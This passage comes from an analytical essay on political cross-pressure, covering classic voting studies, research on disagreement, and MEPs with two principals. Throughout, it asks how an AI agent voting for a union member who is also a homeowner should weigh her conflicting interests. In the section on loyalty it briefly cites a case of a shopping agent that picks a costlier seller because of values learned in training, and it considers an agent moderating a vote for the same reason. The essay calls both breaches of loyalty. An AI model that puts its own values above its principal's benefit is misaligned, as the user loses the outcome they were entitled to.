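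Broockman and Lauderdale describe voters with mixed views as cross-pressured, but they mean pressure from the voters' own attitudes, and their evidence doesn't show that belonging to opposing groups produced the mixture. The evidence is still useful here because it shows how an evaluator could misread an AI agent. An evaluator who averaged the worker's votes on the line and the apartments would report that her agent moderates, even though it had given each group everything it wanted on one issue and nothing on the other.

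### When a group can punish a member

So far the worker's memberships have affected her agent only through the size of the line. A group can also punish disloyalty. Suppose interests are linear again, with a union weight of 0.55, and the association expels any member it sees backing a plan above 0.7. Expulsion would be a loss of 0.05 for the worker.

If the association is certain to find out, the full plan is worth 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 to her, while a plan of 0.7 carries no penalty and is worth 0.52, so the agent chooses 0.7. It moderates to protect her standing among her neighbours, much as a person might if she expected to have to explain her vote to them.

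If the association might not find out, the agent compares the certain loss of 0.03 from stopping at 0.7 with the expected penalty from going further. Stopping is better only if the chance of detection exceeds 0.03/0.05, or 0.6. Detection would easily be that likely for a public comment filed in the worker's name, but might not be for a secret ballot. The agent could therefore support a shorter line in public and vote for the full plan in private.

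This calculation assumes that the position the agent backs wins, but one vote rarely decides the result in a large union. If the worker's vote had a one in a hundred chance of being decisive, voting for 1 instead of 0.7 would be worth only 0.0003 to her. A detection chance of just 0.6 percent would then be enough to keep the agent at 0.7. Social penalties could therefore matter much more than the policy itself in large groups, because she faces them whether or not her vote changes the outcome.

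Penalties can also push the agent away from the middle. Suppose the union also expels anyone it sees backing less than 0.9, at the same cost to her of 0.05, and that both groups always find out. If the agent's position decides the outcome, backing 0.7 is now worth 0.47 and backing the full plan is worth 0.50, so the agent returns to the full plan. A position of 0.8 would offend both groups and leave her with 0.43. If her vote again has only a one in a hundred chance of mattering and neither group punishes abstention, the agent does best to abstain, because that avoids both penalties and gives up only a small chance of influencing the result. Pinner's affiliative cross-pressure could therefore lead even an agent that only calculates to withdraw.

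### What loyalty requires

The law of agency offers an argument that an agent that trades in this way is doing its job, though it may look cold. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the American rule that an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in all matters connected with their relationship. The principal here is the worker, so the wishes of the union and the association count only as far as they affect her. If her interests are linear, an agent that backed half the plan for the sake of balance would deliver 0.50 instead of 0.55, giving up part of her benefit to satisfy a preference for compromise that she may not share.

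The rule is different for an agent with principals on opposite sides of a transaction. It must deal fairly and in good faith with each and tell each that it acts for the others. If the union and the association shared an agent, that duty would give it a reason to be even-handed, but one principal's two loyalties don't create the same duty.

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, apply the duty of loyalty to AI agents that shop for people. In their example, a user wants a phonograph for under $500, and two sellers offer the same model. The agent picks the more expensive one because that seller campaigns against animal cruelty, a cause that fits the values the agent learned in training. Riedl and Desai interpret loyalty as maximising the principal's benefit within the law, and they consider this choice a breach because the agent has put its own values ahead of the user's benefit.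 Their argument extends naturally to an agent whose training favours balanced political positions. If such an agent moderated the worker's vote for that reason, it would be putting a value she had not chosen ahead of her benefit.

This argument uses the law as a model, since the duty of loyalty does not yet bind the software itself. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) explains that the law treats an AI agent as an instrument of the person who uses it. The paper argues that legislation should place the duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, starting with health care and finance. Its main concern is a company that steers users toward its own products, as when a travel agent books a costly partner hotel. A rule against such conflicts would stop a developer from selling the worker's vote to the union, but it would not settle how much her job should count against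 her quiet street, because both interests are hers.

*AI Agents are not ready* raises a more basic doubt about whether an AI agent's loyalty can ever be undivided. The agent's behaviour depends on its training objectives, the provider's policies and instructions that the user did not write. If so, any of these might move the agent toward the middle for reasons unrelated to the worker's interests.

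The legal duty is also narrower than an instruction to maximise someone's interests. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, distinguishes agents, who extend the principal's will, from fiduciaries who act in someone's place and decide what is best for them. An agent must interpret the principal's instructions as it reasonably believes she would want when it acts, and she can give it new ones at any time. DeMott, the Reporter for the Restatement, illustrates the importance of control with a 2013 Supreme Court case about a California ballot initiative against same-sex marriage. The initiative's sponsors wanted to defend it as agents of the people of California. The Court held that they weren't agents, partly because they answered to no one and decided for themselves what to argue.

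An AI agent that calculated the worker's net stake and voted on it without giving her any say would be in a similar position. Suppose she has told it that she wants to stay on good terms with her neighbours and would accept a shorter line. If the agent voted for the full plan because it scores 0.55, it would replace her judgement with its own. Loyalty in DeMott's sense requires the agent to back the shorter line, whatever the plans score. Riedl and Desai's version could also support the shorter line, but only if the agent counted her wish to stay on good terms with her neighbours among her benefits.

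### Why the agent might still stop short

The most direct reply to the trading argument is that few real interests are linear. The first miles of a new line may create most of the jobs, and the last miles may bring the trains closest to the worker's house. Only a little of this is needed to change the result. Suppose her interests are a blend, in which a share *a* behaves like the squared losses and the rest stays linear. At a union weight of 0.55, the best position is

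x = 0.5 + 0.05/*a*,

or 1 if that figure is higher. With *a* = 0.2 the agent backs 0.75, and it backs the full plan only if *a* is 0.1 or less. The jump from one extreme to the other is therefore a fragile result, at least when the two loyalties are as close in weight as these. If the union weight were 0.95, even fully squared losses would leave the agent at 0.95.

Interests can also curve the other way. A line that stopped short of the city centre might bring most of the construction noise and few of the passengers. The worker would then be better off with either the whole line or none, and an agent maximizing a weighted sum would never choose the shortened line, whatever the weights. Whether trading leads to moderation therefore depends on facts about rail lines and neighbourhoods as much as on the agent's design.

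A second reason for caution is that the agent may not know the weights. Yang and colleagues leave varied, task-dependent weights to future work. Uncertainty alone, however, does not make a linear agent moderate. Suppose the union weight is equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.65. An agent that maximises the expected total uses the average, 0.55, and backs the full plan as confidently as before. An agent that wants to limit its worst mistake chooses x = 0.75 instead. If the true weight is 0.65, stopping at x leaves the worker 0.30(1 − x) worse off than the best choice would, and if it is 0.45, going as far as x leaves her 0.10x worse off. The larger of these losses is smallest at x = 0.75. The agent takes this middle position because it is cautious about error, and the worker's interests alone don't require that caution.

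The agent can often do better by asking. If it learned the true weight before voting, it would back the full plan if the weight were 0.65 and no line if it were 0.45, raising the average total from 0.55 to 0.60. The answer is worth 0.05, so the agent should ask whenever the burden of interrupting her is smaller than that. For high-stakes actions, Genasci Smith and colleagues would require companies to get the user's consent first. The question should include the facts that could change her mind, such as the chance that the association might drop her.

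Asking also brings the person who feels the conflict back into the decision. She may delay answering, as cross-pressured voters in Erie County delayed their decisions, and the vote may close before she replies. Or she may think of the neighbours she will meet the next morning and tell the agent to support a line of 0.6. A loyal agent would then cast a moderate vote even if all its calculations favoured the full plan.

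## What later studies of people found

If the transport worker decides for herself, the classic account expects her to hesitate, lose interest or settle for something in between. The main evidence for that account came from the Erie County and Elmira studies. From the late 1960s, researchers reanalyzed that evidence with better statistical methods, and part of the effect disappeared.

### When two group effects only add up

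Suppose that turnout is 20 percentage points higher among rich people than among poor people, that it is 10 points higher among Protestants than among Catholics, and that nothing else affects it. If 60 percent of poor Catholics vote, then 70 percent of poor Protestants, 80 percent of rich Catholics and 90 percent of rich Protestants will vote. The conflict between religion and wealth has no effect in these invented figures, because the separate effects of religion and wealth simply add together. But rich Catholics and poor Protestants, the cross-pressured groups in Erie County, would still seem to have withdrawn when compared with rich Protestants.

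If conflict itself matters, cross-pressured people must differ from what that addition predicts. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction. It is the coefficient *d* in

turnout = a + b(rich) + c(Protestant) + d(rich × Protestant),

where each bracket is 1 for people who fit the description and 0 for everyone else. In the example *d* is zero. If only 70 percent of rich Catholics and 60 percent of poor Protestants voted, both groups would be 10 points below the prediction and *d* would be 20.

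The same problem affects the evidence on vote choice. In Erie County, the middle categories of voters split fairly evenly between the parties. If the effects of two group loyalties simply added together, these voters would split that way even if none of them felt torn.

In his 1972 dissertation, *Status Inconsistency, Cross-Pressures, and Voting*, Books argued that the term "cross-pressure" is redundant unless the influences of a voter's groups interact, because otherwise anyone who knows her groups can already predict what she will do. He also noticed that two theories of how people cope with conflicting influences predict different patterns. If people follow one influence and ignore the other, their average will fall somewhere between those of the groups that face no conflict. If the conflict puts them under stress, they may fall outside that range, by staying at home in unusual numbers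 or voting for a radical party.

The re-analyses reached different conclusions. In 1969 the sociologist David Segal reported interactions between Americans' social positions in predicting both non-voting and voting Democratic. Books objects that Segal only compared percentages in tables, which can suggest an interaction but can't establish its form. According to Books, another sociologist, Patrick Horan, re-analysed the Elmira data and found that a model with interactions explained no more than one without them. This weakens the Elmira findings on religion and class. But Horan's variables were social positions, so his result doesn't settle whether disagreement among friends and relatives has its own effect.

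Findings on conflicting attitudes were just as mixed. Peter Sperlich did not find the expected pattern of late decisions, non-voting and split tickets among cross-pressured voters in the 1960 presidential election. Richard Boyd studied the elections of 1956, 1960 and 1964 and found that some combinations of conflicting attitudes led people to desert their party more often than the separate attitudes would predict.

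Books did his own tests with survey data from the 1968 election, in which George Wallace ran as a third-party candidate against Hubert Humphrey and Richard Nixon. The survey asked people whom their spouse, a relative or a friend had told them to vote for. The counts below are calculated from the percentages he published.

| Who gave the advice | Non-voters when both backed the same major party | Non-voters when they backed different major parties |
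|---|---|---|
| Spouse and relative | 3 of 30 | 2 of 14 |
| Spouse and friend | 4 of 32 | 3 of 17 |
| Relative and friend | 3 of 40 | 7 of 29 |

People with conflicting advice stayed home somewhat more often in each row, but the numbers are tiny. Only the last pairing came close to a statistically significant interaction (p = 0.051). People with conflicting advice were no more likely to vote for Wallace. Across the three pairings, he got 1 of 48 votes from people whose advisers backed different major parties and 6 of 92 from people whose advisers agreed on one.

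Books's analysis of conflicting attitudes covered almost 1,500 people. Among those who leaned toward one party but preferred the other party's candidate, 22 percent did not vote, compared with 19 percent of those whose party and candidate matched. The highest rate, 38 percent, was among people with no clear preference for a party or a candidate. That looks more like indifference than conflict, as Books suspected. Wallace did better among people torn between party and candidate, winning about 16 percent of their votes, compared with 7 percent from people whose preferences matched. So conflicting views may sometimes push a person toward a radical option, though Wallace also did well among people with no clear party preference.

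Books concluded that cross-pressure as a separate variable is "apparently a chimera", but his evidence doesn't justify quite that much confidence. The samples for conflicting advice ran from 51 to 94 people, far too few to detect a modest interaction. Some of his regression results also look wrong. In several comparisons, the share of variation explained falls when he adds terms, which can't happen in an ordinary regression on the same data. He did establish that a table of percentages isn't enough to identify a cross-pressure effect, and most of the classic evidence came from such tables.

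An interaction wouldn't prove that anyone felt torn. The agent that sets its effort by the worker's net stake, for example, would make an effort of 0.55 if it had only her union interests to serve, 0.45 if it had only her interests as a homeowner, and 0.10 if it had both. This large interaction comes only from subtracting one stake from the other. To detect an interaction in an AI agent, a researcher who compared the worker with people who have only one of her memberships would also need a principal with neither.

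### From groups to conversations

When interest in the hypothesis revived, researchers mostly asked people about their conversations instead of their groups. They studied cross-cutting exposure, which Kobilke (2024), in *Cross-Cutting Exposure*, defines as encounters with views opposed to one's own. Surveys can measure this quite easily by asking people how often they hear such views or by mapping whom they talk to.

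Exposure to disagreement differs from overlapping membership. A transport worker who argues about a train line with her brother-in-law is exposed to disagreement, even if she belongs to no group that opposes the line. A member of both the union and the homeowners' association might never hear an argument about it, if each group assumes that its members agree. She is still cross-pressured, because the two groups want different things from her.

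Huckfeldt, Mendez and Osborn (2004), in *Disagreement, Ambivalence, and Engagement*, used the 2000 National Election Study, a large survey of American voters, to describe whom people talked politics with. Some talked with nobody. Others talked mostly with people who shared their choice for president, people who favoured another candidate, or people who were undecided. A simple count of disagreements misses these differences, because a voter whose friends are all undecided hears little opposition but also gets little support.

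Nir (2005), in *Ambivalent social networks and their consequences for participation*, pointed out that earlier studies had measured how much opposition a person meets, although the cross-pressure hypothesis is about being caught between two sides. Suppose two workers support the new line. Everyone the first worker knows opposes it, while the second worker's friends are evenly split. A measure of opposition would give the first worker the higher score, although the second is the one pulled in both directions, as in Simmel's account.

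Nir therefore built a separate measure for mixed networks and applied it to 1,555 Americans interviewed for the 2000 election study. Nir found that the pressures were "hardly detrimental to participation" and helped people form considered preferences between the candidates. This fits Simmel's hopeful view of conflicting circles better than the Erie County picture of voters who changed the subject. But the study covers only one election, and it was unusually close, so even hesitant voters had reason to think their vote might count.

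The strength of the relationship might matter too. In Erie County, disagreement in the family delayed voters' decisions most. Matthes, Marquart and von Sikorski (2021), in *Like-minded and cross-cutting talk, network characteristics, and political participation online and offline*, tested this by surveying 336 Austrians twice, about four weeks apart, in 2015. Students had recruited the participants from their own contacts. The survey asked how often they had talked politics with people who agreed with them and with people who disagreed. It separated strong ties, such as partners, relatives and friends, from weak ties, such as neighbours, colleagues and distant online contacts. The team knew how politically active each person had been in the first round, so it could test whether disagreement predicted a change in activity.

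Disagreement with strong ties made no difference. Disagreement with weak ties predicted less online participation, such as signing petitions or sharing political messages, but had no detectable effect on offline participation. The team suggests that close relationships can survive a political argument, but that posting an opinion where a colleague will see it puts a looser relationship at risk. That is plausible. Neighbours and colleagues are also the survey's closest equivalent to the members of a homeowners' association and a union, but I would not rely much on the result.

 

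The team ran eight such tests. If disagreement and agreement had no effect, at least one of eight independent tests would still come out significant about one time in three.

*A meta-analysis of the effects of cross-cutting exposure on political participation* (Matthes, Knoll and colleagues, 2019) pooled 48 studies with more than 70,000 participants. The average correlation between hearing opposing views and taking part in politics was 0.002, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.05. If half of the population heard opposing views and half took part in politics, a correlation of −0.04 would mean that 48 percent of those who heard opposing views took part, against 52 percent of those who didn't. The pooled data therefore rule out a large average withdrawal from politics, but not a gap of a few percentage points.

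An average near zero could result from disagreement encouraging some people to take part and discouraging others. The meta-analysis looked for such differences and found no explanation in the topic, in where or from whom people heard the opposing view, in whether they took part online or offline, or in whether the study was a survey or an experiment. The mix Nir described, or conflict between groups, may still matter, because a correlation with exposure measures neither.

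### Voters at odds with their own party

The evidence is stronger for conflict among a person's own views, which researchers have studied with an experiment in a real election. In the 2015 race for governor of Kentucky, the Democrat, Jack Conway, wanted to keep Kynect, the state's health insurance exchange, and the Republican, Matt Bevin, wanted to abolish it. In *Cross-Pressure and Voting Behavior*, Endres and Panagopoulos used an automated telephone survey of 23,848 registered voters to find people who disagreed with their own party's candidate about Kynect. About 22 percent of partisans did.

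The experiment covered 3,174 of these people. All of them received a phone call or postcard that urged them to vote and mentioned Kynect as an important issue. For a random part of each group, the message also gave the two candidates' positions. Everyone in the experiment had conflicting preferences, and the treatment made the conflict easier to notice.

On the telephone, the extra information raised the share of people who intended to vote for the other party by 7.8 percentage points but had almost no effect on the share who said they would abstain. When Endres and Panagopoulos called back after the election, the difference in reported defection had shrunk to 2.5 points, which could easily be chance. The postcards had no clear effect on how people said they had voted.

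Based on official records, however, the information seems to have reduced turnout by 2.8 points in the full telephone sample. Endres and Panagopoulos also looked separately at people whose stated age and sex matched the voter file, since someone else in the household might otherwise have answered the phone. Turnout in these groups fell by 8.1 points after the telephone message and by 4.2 points after the postcard. Only the 8.1-point drop is statistically convincing. The other two estimates pass even a lenient threshold only because the test doesn't account for the possibility that turnout might rise. The researchers had not planned the analysis of matched voters in advance.

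The experiment is still the best evidence that awareness of a conflict can keep people from voting. It also suggests that asking people about their plans won't reveal this effect, because hardly anyone said they planned to abstain. An AI agent that told the transport worker what her union and her association each wanted would give her much the same treatment as the Kentucky voters got, and might make her less likely to answer its questions.

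Endres and Panagopoulos give two reasons why abstaining could be sensible. A voter who agrees with each candidate on something may not know which would be better for her, or may think the difference between them isn't worth a trip to the polls. Either way, she could abstain without distress.

Evidence from Europe covers more elections but comes only from surveys. The dissertation *Issue Cross-Pressures and Electoral Behavior in Western Europe* (He, 2017) concerns voters whose opinions on different issues point to different parties. It describes how they might respond by rethinking an opinion, treating one of the issues as less important, or choosing on other grounds, such as the party leader's experience. British voters in 2010 seem to have done something like the last, since the more their opinions conflicted, the less their votes depended on issues.

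Cross-pressured voters in He's data also decided later how to vote, across 16 national elections in the Netherlands, Britain and Germany. This is the closest match to the original Erie County finding. In a smaller set of Dutch and British elections, they were also less motivated to vote, and this effect was larger where two parties dominated. A torn voter in a two-party system has only one alternative, while voters in a multi-party system can often find a party that suits most of their opinions. He's result therefore suggests a drawback of the two-party systems that Lipset preferred.

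The German panels showed no strong overall relationship between cross-pressure and switching parties between elections. The exception was people with no party loyalty and relatively high cognitive ability, whose votes became less stable under cross-pressure. The effects on turnout and on when voters decided also varied by country and election, so these findings don't establish a general law of how cross-pressured voters behave.

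### Does disagreement soften people's views?

Voting studies can show who didn't vote, but they provide little evidence of whether anyone's opinions became more moderate. Research on polarisation comes closer to measuring this, though much of it measures affective polarisation, which is how much people dislike the other party's supporters. A drop in dislike would support Lipset's claim about tolerance, but it wouldn't mean that people's opinions had become more moderate.

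Bruns (2024), in *Reviewing the Evidence on Cross-Cutting Exposure and (De)polarisation*, reports on a conference talk in which Biying Wu-Ouyang presented an unfinished review of 63 articles on how exposure to opposing views affects polarisation. About 31 percent of the studies found that exposure directly reduced polarisation, and 42 percent found no direct effect. Most findings of a reduction came from surveys that questioned people once, while most null results came from experiments, panels that questioned the same people repeatedly, and computational studies designed to resemble experiments.

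We would expect this pattern if moderate people seek out mixed company, or at least don't avoid it. A single survey would then show that people who hear both sides are more moderate, even if hearing both sides had never changed anyone's mind. Panels and experiments are better at separating whether mixed company makes people moderate or moderate people end up in mixed company, so their null results deserve more weight than a count of studies gives them. Results also depended on what was measured. Studies of feelings about candidates mostly found less polarisation, while studies of parties or issues mostly found no effect. The issue results are the relevant ones for the worker, since she has to take a position on a rail line.

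Individual experiments point in several directions. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*

A 2022 paper describes one study in which seeing opposing views on Twitter increased polarisation, and a two-month study in which news from the other side on Facebook reduced dislike of opponents. In *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, researchers paid American liberals to read sites such as Breitbart, and conservatives to read sites such as Mother Jones, for 12 days, and found little sign of a backlash. Tone may explain some of the variation. In *When Disagreement Becomes Uncivil on Social Media*, a two-wave panel study, Chen, Song and Guo (2024) found that exposure to opposing views polarised people partly because it exposed them to uncivil messages.

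At least in Britain, talking to political opponents does more to moderate people than reading their views. *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* reports that conversations between supporters of different parties reduced polarisation, but less so when the two disagreed about the topic. This is a difficulty for the cross-pressure hypothesis, because if disagreement moderated people, conversations with more of it should have reduced polarisation more. Perhaps people warmed to each other because they found they had something in common.

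Such effects also tend to be small and short-lived. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) pooled 77 treatments from 25 studies that tried to reduce hostility between American partisans. On average, the treatments shifted hostility by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the change faded within two weeks. But a brief treatment is very different from belonging to two groups for 20 years. The worker sees her neighbours every week, and that continual pressure might have effects that a single conversation can't.

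### More company, mostly like-minded

Before the 1996 presidential election, Mutz surveyed Americans about the people with whom they discussed politics. She argued from the data that like-minded company encourages people to take part in politics, while mixed company makes them more tolerant. For *The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere* (Mutz, 2025), she asked a new national sample the same questions in 2020, in the same order and the same number of weeks before the election.

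Americans had an average of 2.01 political discussion partners in 2020, up from 1.66. The share who could name none fell from 24 to 13 percent. Nearly all of the growth came from like-minded partners. The number of opposing partners hardly changed, and the number of neutral ones fell. Over the same period, political participation rose, tolerance declined, and people's awareness of the reasons behind opposing views fell relative to their awareness of the reasons behind their own.

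Mutz's theory predicted this combination, which counts in its favour. But two surveys 24 years apart can't establish the cause, because hostility between the parties grew over the same years and might explain both who people talk with and how they behave. People met about as many opponents as before, so a drop in opposition can't explain the rise in participation. If conversation contributed to the rise, encouragement from allies is a likelier reason than relief from cross-pressure. That would fit the meta-analysis, in which opposition alone made no difference. The Austrian panel doesn't support this explanation, though, because like-minded talk had no detectable effect on participation there, at least over four weeks.

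Moderation might also accompany withdrawal. Kołczyńska's *Does polarization increase participation?* reviewed 25 articles and found that more polarised people participate more. A union's homeowning members might attend fewer meetings as their views about the line grew milder.

### Which responses have support

Delay has the firmest support. It appeared in Erie County and in He's study of European elections, although Sperlich did not find it in 1960 and Nir's respondents with mixed networks formed considered preferences without much trouble. The evidence for withdrawal depends on the kind of conflict. Hearing opposing views doesn't keep people away from politics on average, but disagreeing with their own party sometimes does, and having only two parties to choose from seems to strengthen this effect. A yes-or-no ballot on the union's full plan would put the transport worker in a similar position.

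Side-taking is harder to assess because most voters eventually have to pick a side. The Kentucky voters who planned to defect show how quickly a person can lean toward one loyalty and then drift back. Better-designed studies find less moderation. Most studies measured feelings about opponents, though the hypothesis also concerns positions on issues.

Hardly any of this research examined people who belong to groups with opposing demands. Books's respondents come closest, because their relatives and friends gave them conflicting advice, but each test included fewer than a hundred of them. The studies also didn't measure what the groups did, so they can't settle Truman's claim about restraint on groups.

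## Which mechanism restrains people, and whether an agent could share it

A union member may leave her ballot blank because she can't decide, because she dreads an argument with her neighbours, or because she has little to gain from either result. The ballot doesn't show which. The cause matters once she has an agent, because an agent can easily calculate that she has little to gain, but it has no neighbours, so dread of arguing with them can't restrain it.

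### Undecided, or afraid of an argument

*The Consequences of Cross-Cutting Networks for Political Participation* (Mutz, 2002) is the most detailed attempt to separate indecision from fear of conflict. By the late 1970s, most political scientists had given up on the cross-pressure hypothesis. Mutz thought they had measured the wrong thing by inferring cross-pressure from people's social categories, so she used two national telephone surveys in which people described the individuals they talked to.

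In the first survey, from the 1992 election, people named up to five discussion partners and the presidential candidate each one supported. Mutz scored each pair 0 if they agreed, 1 if either was neutral and 2 if they disagreed. In the second survey, just before the 1996 election, 780 people answered five questions about their disagreements with each of up to three partners, more than 1,700 partners in all. She weighted the answers by how often the two discussed politics, so a partner who disagreed but rarely talked about politics counted for little.

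People who encountered more disagreement were less likely to vote for president or Congress and less active in campaigns. They also chose a presidential candidate later, and in 1996 they were less likely to say they would vote. These results held after Mutz controlled for political interest, strength of party attachment and how much people talked about politics. She calls the link with voting sizable but reports it in probit coefficients, which don't convert directly into percentage points of turnout. The later meta-analysis found an average correlation near zero, which is a reason not to expect a large effect everywhere.

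Mutz proposed two ways disagreement could lead people to withdraw. One is ambivalence, in which friends give a person good reasons for the other side and she no longer knows what she wants. The other is social accountability, in which she may know what she wants, but taking a side would offend somebody she has to get along with.

To measure ambivalence she used the formula

A = I − D,

where I is the average strength of a person's feelings about her two preferred candidates and D is the difference between her ratings of them. Take a scale from 0 to 10 on which 5 is neutral. A voter who rates both candidates 9 feels strongly about each (I = 4) and can't separate them (D = 0), so she scores 4. A voter who rates both 5 scores 0, because she is indifferent. A voter who gives one candidate 9 and the other 1 scores −4.

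Ambivalent people took less part in the campaign and decided later. But when Mutz added ambivalence to her models, the link between disagreement and participation shrank only a little in most cases, so ambivalence was at best a partial explanation. The link stayed statistically significant in two of four comparisons and fell just short in the other two.

The remaining explanation was accountability, which she tested in two ways. She first separated activities that involve facing opponents, such as trying to change someone's vote, from activities that don't, such as going to a rally, giving money or putting up a yard sign. The link between disagreement and participation came mainly from the confrontational activities, but the difference between the two kinds was not statistically significant. The classification is also debatable, since a yard sign shows the neighbors whom someone supports.

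Mutz's second test is more convincing. The 1996 survey included four questions about avoiding political talk, for instance because it leads to arguments or makes enemies. Mutz split respondents at the median on conflict avoidance. Mixed company was associated with a lower intention to vote mainly among those who avoided conflict more, and once she accounted for this difference and for ambivalence, the original link almost disappeared. However, she could run the full comparison on only one outcome, and the four questions formed a fairly rough scale.

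Politically mixed company was associated with more ambivalence mainly among people who disliked conflict. If good arguments from friends were producing the ambivalence, people who enjoy political argument should have been affected too. Mutz concludes that worry about relationships explained most of the effect, including most of what looked like indecision. She allows that some people may have sounded ambivalent only because they didn't want to commit themselves in front of an interviewer.

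Voting is secret, so it is odd that fear of other people should affect it. Mutz's explanation is that people who say they voted will probably be asked whom they voted for. By staying home, they avoid having to choose between an awkward answer and a lie.

All of this evidence comes from comparing different people at one time. Campaigning may bring people like-minded friends, which would produce the same link in reverse. Mutz replies that this can't explain turnout, because voting doesn't introduce anyone to new friends. That is a fair reply, but a common cause is harder to rule out. Mild opinions might lead someone to keep mixed company, see little difference between the candidates and stay at home, without any of these three causing another. Mutz controlled for interest and partisanship. She also tried to model how people came to have mixed networks, but very little in the data predicted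 that, so the check was weak. The split between her two routes is even less certain, because it assumes that disagreement came first, then ambivalence, then withdrawal.

### Answering to two audiences

Experiments remove some of these doubts because the experimenter decides who faces which audience. The psychologists Melanie Green, Penny Visser and Philip Tetlock published one in 2000. As Mutz describes it, they varied whether people encountered arguments on opposite sides of an issue, and whether they had to answer to a united or a divided constituency. People who had to answer to opposed constituencies tried to avoid the decision by passing it to someone else, putting it off or leaving the situation.

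Mutz cites the same experiment to support the point that awareness of conflicting considerations can instead lead to more complex reasoning, in which a person recognises that each side has a case. This suggests that having to face both audiences encourages evasion, while knowing both sets of arguments makes a complex compromise possible. Mutz also warns against confusing complex reasoning with a middle position. The transport worker could fully understand her neighbours' case for a quiet street and still want the whole line.

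Earlier work helps explain why evasion is attractive. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) predicted that people who know an audience's views, and have not yet committed themselves, will take the easy course and adopt a position the audience finds acceptable. Someone facing two opposed audiences has no such position to adopt, and must either work out a compromise, which takes effort, or avoid deciding.

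Handing her vote to an AI agent could itself let the worker escape the cross-pressure. When a neighbour asks why she backed the line, she can answer that her agent handles those ballots. If the neighbour accepts this, she avoids the social conflict that, on Mutz's evidence, keeps people like her at home, and her interests count in a vote she might otherwise have skipped. If the neighbour holds her responsible anyway, she has gained nothing and may have to defend a vote she didn't choose.

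### When conflict hardens people

Festinger's theory of dissonance predicts the opposite, that conflict can harden a person's commitment to one side. *Cross Pressure* describes how this could happen even when the conflict lies between groups. A person can persuade herself that all her friends agree with her, or choose her close companions from one side only. Someone who can't decide may instead persuade herself that her friends hold conflicting views, to excuse her own hesitation.

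For the 1992 survey that Mutz used, researchers also questioned the discussion partners, which the voting studies of the 1940s had not done. People reported their partner's choice of candidate correctly in 78 percent of pairs. In 12 percent they may have imagined more agreement than there was, and in 9 percent they wrongly reported that their partner supported a different candidate from the one they favoured themselves. Misperception is therefore too rare to account for most of the disagreement that people report.

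The possibility that partisans choose one-sided company is harder to rule out. A woman who dropped her Republican friends after committing herself to the Democrats would appear in a survey as an active partisan with a like-minded network, and Mutz explains that pattern by saying that like-minded company encourages people to participate. Mutz's results do count against hardening as the usual response among people who stay in mixed company. If disagreement typically made them more zealous, they should have campaigned more than others, but they campaigned less. Some of them may still have hardened, because the results are averages.

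### Legislators with two masters

Most voters can ignore conflicting pressures until election day, but legislators have to vote on hundreds of proposals while organisations with power over their careers watch. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) are a useful case because they normally belong to both a national party and a European group that unites similar parties from different countries. Voters matter less to MEPs than these organisations do. Meserve, Robbins and Thames report in *Multiple Principals and Legislative Cohesion* that earlier research found little sign of a direct tie between MEPs and the electorate.

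An MEP resembles the worker more than the worker's agent, because two organisations can each punish her for a disloyal vote. The agent has one principal and nothing of its own to lose. We can still learn from MEPs how a professional delegate behaves when no vote will please everyone.

Cross-pressured people often take a side. In *Parliamentary behaviour with two principals*, Hix (2002) asked whether MEPs follow the national party that controls their election or the European group that controls their influence inside the parliament. National parties' policies were the strongest predictor of their votes. But the party and the group are not always in conflict. Oh notes that members of the same European group have voted together to a considerable degree over time.

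Party leaders and voters can also pull a legislator in different directions. *Political Institutions, Competing Principals, and Party Unity in Legislative Voting* (Carey, 2005) compared voting records from 17 countries. It measured a party's unity on each vote as the difference between the shares of its voting members who said yes and no, so a party that split 90 to 10 scored 0.8. It then averaged the scores, giving closer votes more weight. Unity was 0.09 lower, about half a standard deviation, where candidates from the same party had to compete for personal votes, which makes them depend more on voters and less on party leaders.

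Presidents seem to have a similar effect. In parliamentary systems, belonging to the government raised a party's unity by 0.11. That advantage disappeared in systems with a powerful elected president, who can press the same legislators independently of their party leaders. The published version, *Competing Principals, Political Institutions, and Party Unity in Legislative Voting* (Carey, 2007), covers 19 countries and reports the same pattern. Carey infers the competing pressures from each country's institutions, so his figures don't show what an individual legislator did when her principals disagreed.

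Mühlböck and Yordanova (2017) analysed recorded votes from the European Parliament's sixth term and found that MEPs tended to abstain strategically when their national party, their European group and their country's minister held different positions. MEPs can also sign in and then not vote. Font (2020), in *Competing Principals and Non-Vote Decisions in the European Parliament*, studied final votes on 395 legislative acts between 2009 and 2014 and found that this was about twice as common as formal abstention. Unlike abstaining, it lets an MEP plausibly say she missed the vote by accident.

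Font treated an MEP as cross-pressured when most of her national party voted differently from most of her European group. The predicted chance that she would be present but not vote was 4 percent when the two agreed and 21 percent when they disagreed, so roughly four in five cross-pressured members still cast a vote of some kind.

The closeness of the vote made a large difference:

| Expected result | Present but not voting, party and group agree | Present but not voting, party and group disagree |
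|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 5% | 34% |
| Very close | about 3% | about 3% |

This looks like calculation. When the result is certain, a cross-pressured MEP gains nothing by voting and will displease one of her principals, much like the worker whose agent abstains because her single vote hardly matters. Voting becomes worth that displeasure when the result is in doubt. Discomfort alone would not obviously fade on close votes, since both organisations then have more reason to care what she does. Another possible explanation is that party managers may chase absent members harder before a close vote. Font also measured closeness from the final count, which assumes that MEPs expected a close result.

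It is much less clear whether legislators moderate, because a final vote offers no middle position. Any compromise would have to appear earlier, in drafting or amendments, which Font left out. In *Representation, Competing Principals, and Waffling on Bills in US Legislatures*, Kirkland and Harden (2016) expect legislators caught between party leaders and constituents to support a bill at first and change their minds later. This might look like moderation, but such a legislator would have fully backed each side at different times.

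Voting rules also affect what withdrawal achieves. Carey points out that on a close vote, switching sides changes the margin by twice as much as abstaining. If the union's full plan is ahead by two votes with the worker's support, her abstention cuts the lead to one and her opposition removes it. But some bodies require a majority of all members, as the Russian and Nicaraguan assemblies in Carey's data did, and there an abstention has the same effect as a no vote. In a union with such a rule, an agent that abstained would in effect be voting for the association's side, even if it meant to stay neutral.

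### What could pass to an agent

#### Balance of interests

An agent can have this mechanism in full, provided it knows what its principal stands to gain and lose. But the mechanism guarantees little moderation, since the MEPs mostly vote with their national party, which usually has more to offer them than their European group does.

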